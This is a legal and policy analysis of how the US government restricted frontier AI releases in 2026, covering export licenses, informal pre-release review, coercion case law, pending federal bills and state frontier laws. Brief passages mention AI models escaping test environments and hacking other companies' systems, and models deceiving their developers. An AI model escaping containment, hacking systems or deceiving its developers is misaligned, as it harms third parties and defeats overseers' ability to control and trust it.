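Congress exempted nearly everything the Commerce Department does under the act from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its chapter on court review. Because of the exemption, in section 4821 on govinfo, Commerce doesn't have to follow section 558(c), which normally requires an agency to decide on a license "within a reasonable time" and to give the holder a chance to fix a problem before revoking it. The main exception to the exemption is for hearings on civil penalties.

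The older export statute was similarly exempt from the ordinary rules on court review, and ACUS described licensing decisions under it as "final and unreviewable". When that statute lapsed, presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers. The D.C. Circuit (2010) held that those rules applied during such a lapse, because the emergency statute had no exemption of its own. Congress removed that route to court review in 2018.

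A company can still bring a constitutional claim, or argue that the Commerce Department acted entirely outside its powers. The second argument rarely works. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on a department blacklist. The D.C. Circuit agreed to consider whether the department had exceeded its authority, but it required a clear violation of a specific statutory command, and the company didn't get an injunction.

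Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23, arguing that the directive went beyond the export act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the license requirement a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. Legion had a strong argument that using a model is not exporting it, but that may not be enough under the *Esquel* standard. The department can therefore act on a doubtful reading of the law with little risk that a judge will correct it.

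### Was it prior approval?

The letter's restriction on exporting the two models met all four parts of the test for prior approval. Exports became illegal by default, Anthropic had to apply for permission, and the ban would last until officials allowed them. A willful violation of the act can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

Anthropic needed no permission to launch on June 9, and the letter left it free to serve Americans in the United States, so the release itself was not subject to prior approval. The letter applied to one company and two models, so Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* stated the law too broadly when it concluded that "you need the government's permission to release a frontier AI model".

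The power to send such a letter works like a power to stop a release, since a developer can go ahead until the letter arrives. If it arrives before launch, the developer needs a license from the start for foreign users, but could still launch at home if it could reliably check nationality. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data, and a company with that data might be able to keep serving its American customers if it received such a letter.

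### Did it contradict Executive Order 14409?

The Center for American Progress has an obvious basis for saying that the restriction contradicted the order. Ten days after Trump declined to authorize mandatory licensing for the "release, or distribution" of new models, his Commerce Secretary required a license to distribute two of them to most of the world. But the center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

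The legal reply is convincing. Lutnick relied on the export act and its regulations. Section 3(c) doesn't limit the powers they grant, and section 5(a) preserves them. The order therefore didn't take away any power over access to models that Congress had given the department. If Congress hadn't given it that power, the letter was unlawful with or without Trump's order.

The charge is much stronger as a criticism of policy. The administration had dropped the 2025 rule as a burden on innovation and then presented its review of frontier models as voluntary. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complains that the administration "reached past that executive order" for the "fastest and least answerable instrument it had". The article accepts that the power came from outside the order, but objects that anyone can do so little to check it.

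In July, Kessler made the legal reply harder to defend by telling the House committee that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer ignored the review process in the June order. If the department used an export license to punish a developer for skipping the review, it would make a voluntary program compulsory. That still wouldn't violate section 3(c), but the developer could argue that Congress allowed export controls only for the purposes listed in the act, and that getting developers to join a voluntary program isn't one of them. Anthropic couldn't have gone through the review in any case, since the White House didn't finish the framework until August.

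## When a voluntary review works like a license

In June 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, although no law required it. Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning that developers cannot in practice release a model without official consent, even though that consent is not a license in law.

Critics can call a voluntary review a license, as a political point, if developers habitually ask officials for approval and wait for it. The legal claim requires little less than a ban on launching without approval, and an official's threat to use some other power can serve as one. A developer that would lose its foreign customers for launching without consent is in much the same position as one that would be fined for launching without a license. If officials would have done nothing had the developer refused, it complied by choice, even if unhappily.

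Officials have a legal reason not to call the review a license. An agency may require a license only where the law authorizes it, so an official who admitted that OpenAI needed permission would have to name the statute. That may partly explain why the White House official who disputed Axios' "green light" report flatly denied that anyone had required or granted permission.

### The launch of GPT-5.6

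OpenAI's preview opened on June 26, two weeks after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning open access. By July 8, Axios was reporting that OpenAI had the go-ahead for a broad launch, planned for July 9, so the request delayed broad access by about 13 days.

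OpenAI said only that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. This could mean that officials received a list of partners or that they approved each one. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the partners as vetted by the federal government.

Better evidence came in October from the government's own index of documents it was refusing to release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that 28 of the 30 records were messages telling AI labs which trusted partners were cleared for early access to a covered model. The government said it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. So labs apparently sent their customers' names, and officials replied with the names they had cleared. This fits the reports that officials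 were approving OpenAI's early customers one by one.

The earliest message dates from June 25, the day before OpenAI's preview, and the latest from September 17. The index doesn't name the labs or the models, so some of the messages may concern Anthropic's Mythos 5, which became available again to a list of approved organizations on June 26. Clearing a customer for early access also differs from approving a public launch.

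### The argument for the label

Two of the best-known critics come from different political camps. Dean Ball advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025. His *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), written on the day of OpenAI's preview, argued that Executive Order 14409 had established "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had proved it. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reached the same conclusion after the White House finished its framework in August: "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." Between them, they argue that companies have much to lose by refusing, the criteria are secret and officials choose the early users.

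**Refusing is risky.** Conner reads the June 12 export restriction as an implicit threat against every future frontier model. He also points to the Pentagon's long fight with Anthropic, which began over contract terms and led the department to label the company a supply-chain risk. In March 2026 a federal judge paused the government's ban on Anthropic's tools, writing that the measures "appear designed to punish Anthropic", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. But in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation, as HSF Kramer reported, so a developer can't count on the courts to undo a punishment. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests more cautiously that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because refusal risks national security scrutiny and a damaged reputation.

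The best evidence for this premise comes from officials. They said they restricted Fable 5 after Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw it, and Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department later told Congress that his bureau had tools to use against a developer that ignored the review. But refusing to withdraw a model that officials consider dangerous is different from skipping the review, and there is no public example so far of the government punishing a developer just for skipping it.

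**The criteria are secret.** Ball complained in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The White House went through the finished framework with selected firms on August 4, but everyone else still doesn't know the criteria. A developer that doesn't know the standard can't work out for itself that its model meets it, so it has to ask. Secrecy isn't a defining feature of a license, though, since an agency can publish its criteria and still require one.

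**Officials choose the early users.** Conner imagines the White House giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. He has no evidence that this happened, but argues that it could happen without anyone finding out. Choosing early users gives officials control over a release only if the public launch has to wait for them, and the launch of GPT-5.6 did wait.

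The label fits GPT-5.6. OpenAI planned to launch, officials asked it not to, and it waited until they were satisfied. There is much less public evidence about later models. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in its lawsuit over the framework, alleges that officials apply the review anew to each release. The group also believes that developers are still releasing frontier models every few weeks or months, which suggests that the review isn't delaying most of them for long.

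### The administration's reply

The administration responds that participation is voluntary and that there is no penalty for staying out. Trump's order supports this, and voluntary testing predates it. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to models before deployment since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes a regulatory choke point. The institute adds that Ball had supported sharing significantly more capable models with the center a few weeks before release. Giving government testers a model is therefore not licensing in itself, even for Ball, the best-known advocate of the licensing label.

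Companies may also want the arrangement. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the largest developers gain from it, because they get to shape the rules and the list of trusted partners while smaller rivals struggle to catch up. The article quotes an OpenAI executive who said the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations. If the largest developers do gain, their compliance is poor evidence of coercion. Altman's post suggests that OpenAI didn't welcome the delay to GPT-5.6, but the company could still value the arrangement overall.

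### The August framework and the lawsuit

Outsiders know about the framework mostly from Axios' reporting, which Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) summarizes. The framework reportedly covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, without clearly defining either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model for 30 days, during which it would be kept in a high-security environment with a log of everyone who used it.

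The developer's own employees would also face restrictions on using the model during those 30 days. Trump's order mentions only giving the government access, so these restrictions would be a new burden, and a substantial one for a company whose engineers rely on its latest models.

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, the main federal law on access to government records, and sued on September 1. It argues that secrecy prevents the usual checks, because "courts cannot review action they cannot identify". More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right also urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages of records. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus,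 2026) describes the framework as "very partly" revealed.

On October 30 the government refused to release the framework itself, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government withheld 30 records totaling 60 pages, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

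One of the government's grounds is the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. But in August, an official had reportedly defended the secrecy by saying that the White House wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. A judge would probably want to know whether someone classified the framework later or the official was speaking loosely.

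Protect Democracy also asked for records of the framework's legal authority. The government pointed to a single document, a draft executive order from May 24 that includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If that is all it has, officials probably never prepared a separate legal justification for holding models back. They would need one to require a license, but not much of one for a program that companies are free to ignore.

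### Outside auditors by December 31

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed another voluntary arrangement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball reported it under the headline *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines.

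By December 31, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord nonbinding, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under it.

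Under these terms, the audits aren't licensing, even de facto. The companies hire the auditors, and the reported terms don't require them to wait for an auditor's verdict before launching a model. The audits would become de facto licensing if officials began asking for a clean audit before clearing a model's early customers.

### When pressure becomes coercion

Courts have heard cases about officials who say they are only making requests. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. In its notices, the commission thanked the distributors for their cooperation and told them that it could recommend prosecutions and that the local police had the lists. One distributor responded to the notices by no longer selling the listed books and returning his unsold copies. A police officer usually visited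 him soon after each notice arrived to find out what he had done.

The state argued that the commission only gave advice and had no power to punish anyone. The Supreme Court disagreed, eight to one. It looked at how the system worked in practice and found it was unconstitutional censorship, because people don't lightly ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

The Supreme Court updated the test in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's top financial regulator, had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held unanimously that the alleged conduct, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticize and persuade, but they may not punish or suppress speech through conduct that "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse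 government action." Judges consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

Suppose a Commerce Department official calls a developer in January 2027 and asks it to delay a launch by two weeks. The department can restrict the model's export, and the developer knows what happened to Anthropic. If the official says only that the government would appreciate more time, the developer probably has a weak case. Its case is much stronger if the official adds that nobody wants another letter like the one in June. The public evidence about GPT-5.6 shows a request and a plausible reason for fear, but no explicit threat.

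Both cases protect speech, so they help a developer only if releasing a model counts as speech or the government is trying to control the content of the model's output.

### Who could sue, and over what

A developer could also sue under the Administrative Procedure Act without making a claim about speech, but the act generally allows suits only over final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final only if the agency has finished making its decision and the decision determines someone's rights or obligations or has legal consequences. A request to delay a launch does not meet the second requirement, because it leaves the developer's legal right to release the model unchanged.

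The messages clearing particular customers look more like decisions. A lab could argue that each one settled who would get the model. The government would reply that the lab was legally free to supply anyone, and it would probably win unless there was evidence that it had threatened the lab. The government might also argue that the decision came from the president or his close advisers, whom courts don't treat as an agency. That would be harder to argue for the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Congress created and which Protect Democracy says is an agency.

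A developer that agreed to wait has the more basic problem of convincing a judge that it hadn't really agreed, perhaps after telling the public that it was cooperating. Its injury would also be partly its own doing. The delay might end before the court held a hearing, as OpenAI's 13-day delay probably would have. Judges can still hear a dispute that ends too soon to litigate if the same party is likely to face it again, but the developer would have to want the lawsuit more than good relations with the officials reviewing its next model.

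The people shut out of a preview might be more willing to sue. In *Bantam Books* the distributor gave in, but the publishers sued and won. The notices had named their books, so the link between the pressure and their lost sales was clear. The link was not clear in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), where social media users and two states claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that they had no standing to sue, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating content.

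An ordinary customer who had to wait for GPT-5.6 would face the same objection, since OpenAI might have started with a small preview anyway. A company that officials had removed from OpenAI's customer list would have a better case, similar to the publishers'. But it would need to know that it had been on the list, and the government is withholding the messages that might show this.

### What a formal license would add

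A developer that applied for an ordinary license would have an application on file and an agency responsible for answering it. The agency would have to decide within a reasonable time, and Congress could set a firm deadline. If the agency refused a written application, it would usually have to give prompt notice and briefly state its reasons.

The agency couldn't hold most applicants to secret rules either. If an agency doesn't publish a rule that it should have published, the Freedom of Information Act generally bars it from using the rule against anyone who had no actual notice of it. The companies that attended the August meetings had notice of at least some of the framework's terms, but a new developer that wasn't invited had none.

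A refusal would be final agency action, so the developer could argue in court that the decision was arbitrary or that the agency had treated a rival's similar model more generously. An approval would be valuable because the agency would normally have to follow the act's procedures to withdraw it. An informal go-ahead gives a developer nothing comparable to show customers or investors.

These protections depend on the statute behind the license. Congress left most of them out of the export-control act, so a developer with a formal export license may be hardly better off than one relying on a phone call. Conner wants Congress to hold hearings and then write rules for frontier models. Those rules might let the president temporarily restrict a model. Any use of that power would have to be made public and be open to court review, and Congress might be able to override it.

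## What pending US bills and state laws would require before release

Congress has not passed a law on when a developer may release a frontier model. On December 3, 2026, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require government approval before a model is released. The other leading proposals mostly combine published safety plans, outside testing and a power to stop dangerous models. Existing state laws rely on disclosure.

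None of the federal proposals is close to becoming law. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, lapses that day, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Democrats take over Congress in January, which should help Schiff, though President Trump could veto anything they pass.

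### The MONITOR Act

Hashim and colleagues compared the three main frontier bills the day after Schiff's announcement and call Schiff's bill "a full-on licensing regime". The developer of an advanced model would need approval before releasing it, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system. Independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that examine a developer's models and safety practices, would do the testing.

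This is prior approval because the developer has to submit its model and release is unlawful until the regulator approves it. A bill that requires approval presumably also penalizes developers that release without it. It is still prior approval if private testers evaluate the model, as long as the regulator makes the final decision.

Hashim and colleagues do not report the standard for approval, the deadline or the route of appeal, details that could matter as much as the requirement itself.

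A developer that had to prove its model posed no serious risk might never get approval for a model that is good at hacking. If it only had to show that the benefits outweighed the risks, it would have a fair chance, but the regulator would have a lot of discretion. If the bill set no deadline, the Administrative Procedure Act would require a decision "within a reasonable time", so the developer couldn't plan a launch date. If the bill treated the regulator's silence after 60 days as approval, the license would work like preclearance under the Voting Rights Act.

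A rejected applicant can normally appeal by suing under the Administrative Procedure Act, unless Congress rules that out. But judges tend to defer to an agency's technical predictions, and a lawsuit that takes a year would outlast the commercial life of most frontier models. An appeal would be much more useful if the bill set a fast schedule for it.

The bill also has to specify what needs approval. Developers update their models often, and requiring a license for every update would be far more burdensome than requiring one for each new generation.

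Schiff seems to have moved quickly toward licensing. In September he praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argued that only legislation could make every company accept such monitors. Monitors would inform officials of risks but leave the release decision to the company, while the December bill would give that decision to the government.

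Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does through its informal review. This fairly describes how OpenAI came to launch GPT-5.6. But a license would also bind a developer willing to ignore officials' requests, which the current review does not.

### The FRONTIER Act licenses the auditor and not the model

The FRONTIER Act that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July contains a licensing system too, but the applicants are auditors. The bill divides developers into tiers, and each tier carries the duties of those below it:

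- Any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a transparency report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly compliance audit.
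- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, must also retain a licensed independent verification organization.

An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

A developer may publish its transparency report "before or when" it deploys the model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, so the report need not delay a launch. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, deployment doesn't include giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. A developer could therefore share a model with outside testers without publishing a report, but would need to publish one if it gave the model to 20 companies to use in their business. Releasing the weights of a model it already hosted could require a new report, since the bill lists this among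 the changes that may need a new risk assessment.

The registration duty looks automatic. The sponsors' summary mentions a public registry of developers that have filed, but no power to turn one away.

The safety framework comes closer to restricting release. A large developer must explain in it how it assesses catastrophic risk and decides whether to deploy a model or use it internally, and must then comply with what it publishes. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model that can, without help, plan an attack on a power grid, and then releases one, it breaks the law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The company sets this limit itself, and no official has to approve the release.

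The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. A future Under Secretary probably could not use that power to require government approval of each model, because a court would expect Congress to authorize that clearly.

#### What the private verifiers do

To get a license, a verification organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for its assessments. The Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models it assesses achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering both probability and magnitude. This standard is lenient in one sense, because a very useful model could pass despite a real danger.

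A verifier can lose its license if models it has verified turn out not to meet the standard. It has a defense if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to record every weakness they find, even minor ones.

A developer can release a model without the verifier's approval. The verifier assesses the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards on an ongoing basis and can see unredacted records at any time. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then decide whether to stop the model.

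#### Emergency orders

*Congress moves at tech pace* calls the FRONTIER Act "still a visibility bill at heart" but one with "a big stick attached". The stick is an emergency order that the Secretary could use to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

The Secretary can issue a provisional order, which expires after 45 days, based on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to allow this. A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding.

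Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on March 1, 2027, the day a developer planned to launch. That order expires on April 15. If a final order replaces it that day, the ban continues until July 14, 135 days in total. One 90-day renewal would extend it to October 12. The sponsors' summary sets no limit on the number of renewals, so a model could stay off the market for as long as the Secretary could keep making the finding.

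The developer has better protection than Anthropic had in June. Each order must state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets those conditions or the risk has passed. The developer can ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order, and can then go to the federal district court in Washington and the D.C. Circuit. Congress receives a copy of every order. A developer that violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and criminal liability if the violation is willful.

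An emergency order can stop a release before launch, but that does not make it a prior approval requirement. The definition of "imminent" is the weak point because it covers a risk that is "present or impending", and a Secretary who read "impending" loosely could stop a model over a danger months away.

#### The revised version

The version that Trahan summarized in November keeps private verifiers and a federal power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues rank it as the least prescriptive of the three main bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. They don't mention how long blocking orders would last, so the 45- and 90-day limits may have changed. The July bill remains the only version formally before the House. In September, LegiScan listed it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

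Other negotiators have also settled on a blocking power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would have combined one with a legal duty of care for AI companies. A duty of care is enforced after release, when a victim can sue a company that breaches it. Such a draft would be closer to licensing if it required a company to hold its model back while officials decide whether to block it.

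### The SAFE AI Act draft

The SAFE AI Act comes closer to prior approval than the FRONTIER Act, though its sponsors don't present it as a license. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on November 19. They released a discussion draft on December 2, as Targeted News Service's *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer Release Discussion Draft Text* (2026) reported. A discussion draft is text that sponsors circulate for comment, so it has no bill number or committee yet.

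Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them to customers or internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

This would be prior approval if a developer has to wait for the evaluation result before release and the Secretary can then refuse without going to court. The developer would have to submit its model to the evaluators, release would be unlawful in the meantime, and an official could keep the ban in place, which is preclearance whatever the final bill calls it. If the developer may release the model while testing continues, the Secretary would have only a power to stop a release. The threshold for using that power would still be lower than in the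 July FRONTIER Act, because "unacceptably dangerous" doesn't require the danger to be imminent.

The first reading seems more likely, because a rule that evaluators test a model "before" deployment would achieve little if the company could deploy it on the day the tests began. Maloy's defense of the outline also supports this reading. She said developers should be able to show they have "done their homework" before people widely use their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

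The draft also covers steps well before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or what goes into developing them, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A company under such a limit might need to slow its work even if every finished model would have passed.

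Most of this would take effect 18 months after enactment, but the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If Trump signed the bill on March 1, 2027, a developer could release models without the new evaluations until about September 2028, unless an emergency order stopped it. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the draft's biggest problem. The government probably could not do the job much sooner, because it would have to write the standards and hire evaluators who could otherwise work for the companies they inspect.

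### Testing when the evaluator can't say no

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed licensing AI companies in 2023. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would instead require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a testing program run by the Energy Department. The bill defines these systems mainly by a training threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over whatever the department requested, potentially including source code, training data and weights. They could not deploy a system unless they complied, and a violation would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

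Deployment is therefore unlawful by default, and the developer has to cooperate with officials to lift the ban. The bill makes testing mandatory but doesn't require the system to pass. On paper, a developer that had supplied everything required and completed the tests could release a system with terrible results, and officials couldn't veto it.

The two senators' 2025 bill might in practice give the department something close to a veto. The department decides what information it needs, so it could keep asking for more and maintain that the developer had not yet complied. The bill also sets no date by which the tests must end. A developer facing a penalty of $1 million a day would be unwise to launch while the two disagreed about compliance. Changing a few words would turn the bill into a licensing requirement, and Congress could remove most of the ambiguity by adding a deadline.

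Hawley and Blumenthal evidently saw the program as a first step. Their bill would require the department to propose options for permanent oversight, including "potential nationalization" if artificial superintelligence seemed likely. The bill has not become law. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation of theirs.

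The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, by a set deadline. CAISI couldn't block deployment, and the developer could release the model if the evaluation wasn't finished in time. This isn't prior approval, because the ban on release ends by the deadline whatever officials think of the model.

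The institute worries that the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. If the office had enough staff to test three models properly in a quarter and developers submitted eight, some would be released untested or only partly tested. Because of the deadline, understaffing under this framework could put a dangerous model on the market without a proper evaluation, whereas under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill the resulting delay could keep a harmless model off the market.

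Government testing can be worthwhile even without a power to block the release. A developer that released a model after testers had warned it of a serious danger would be in a poor position if a victim sued, and customers might stay away. Testing would work much better if a bad result could also be used to stop the release.

### Amodei's proposals on training and internal use

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for increasing federal control. In 2025 he wanted Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In November 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government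 power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The wait would apply to internal use, not release. Suppose a company finishes a much stronger model on March 1, 2027. It could sell access that day if no other rule prevented it, but it couldn't use the model to help develop its successor until some time between April 30 and May 30. Officials and outside testers could use that time to look for problems before the model influenced the next generation, but the company wouldn't need anyone's approval when the wait ended. Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

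The hard part is deciding when a model is "much stronger". A company could release four modest improvements and argue that none of them started the clock. Someone would also have to check how the company's staff used the model, which outsiders can't see. This check is probably a better reason to put evaluators inside the labs than pre-release testing, which can be done from outside.

A power to block training could take two forms. The law could let a company start training without approval but allow an official to halt the run after finding a danger, which would be a power to stop applied at an earlier stage. Or it could require the company to submit its plans and wait for a permit before training. A permit requirement would be more restrictive than any of the main bills' rules on release, because an official would have to predict how dangerous a model would be before it existed.

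Anthropic had also been circulating a draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Amodei's essay the following month went much further than one would expect from that criticism.

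### What California, New York and Illinois require

Some states already have frontier laws, and none of these laws requires a developer to get approval before release.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer must publish a report on each new model before or when deploying it. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

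No California official can refuse a release under this law. As with the FRONTIER Act, a large developer violates the statute if it breaks its own published promise not to release a certain kind of model, but it can usually avoid a violation by promising less. The law's effect therefore depends heavily on how seriously the state checks what companies publish. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

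New York came closer to restricting release. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped this prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. A developer will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The largest developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but this filing is not an application for approval.

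Even the original prohibition would not have been a license, because the developer would have judged the risk itself and released the model, and a court would have decided later whether the risk was unreasonable. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a similar prohibition.

Illinois's SB 315 is similar, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors call all three laws "closely related". An official who receives a framework or an incident report learns something about the model but gains no power to delay or block its release.

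The federal sponsors' June draft differed from the state laws in several ways, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It exempted every developer with revenue of $50 million or less, whereas the states use revenue only to identify large developers. It also didn't count a model deceiving its developer as a safety incident. By July the sponsors had moved closer to the states on both points. The emergency order is the main provision in the July bill with no counterpart in the state laws.

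CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, in contrast to 2023, when OpenAI openly advocated licenses. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act fit this description well. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE draft depart from it, which suggests that the consensus was weaker than it looked or that the events of 2026 ended it.

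### The case for approval and the charge of regulatory capture

The sponsors of the stricter bills argue mainly that companies can't be trusted to check themselves. When she released the SAFE outline, Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself," and pointed to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Schiff compares AI to social media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves.

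These are good arguments for outside scrutiny, but they don't by themselves justify requiring approval before release. An inspector with the power to stop models would also end self-policing. The escapes that worry Jacobs happened during testing, so a rule that applied only at public release would have come too late to prevent them. The escapes are a stronger argument for the SAFE draft's coverage of internal use than for the MONITOR Act's license.

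Requiring approval is easier to justify for open models, because the government cannot recall published weights with an emergency order. Congress could require a license only for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, but this would considerably harm the researchers and small companies that depend on open models.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act object to detailed government standards because they say the technology changes too fast. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verifiers, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, praised the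 July bill as "targeted", with uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Freedman's argument counts against writing technical tests into a statute, but it is weaker against a regulator that can update its tests each year, as most licensing agencies can.

Other critics thought the sponsors asked for too little. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the June draft but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal authority would be an excellent first step. The July bill moved in that direction.

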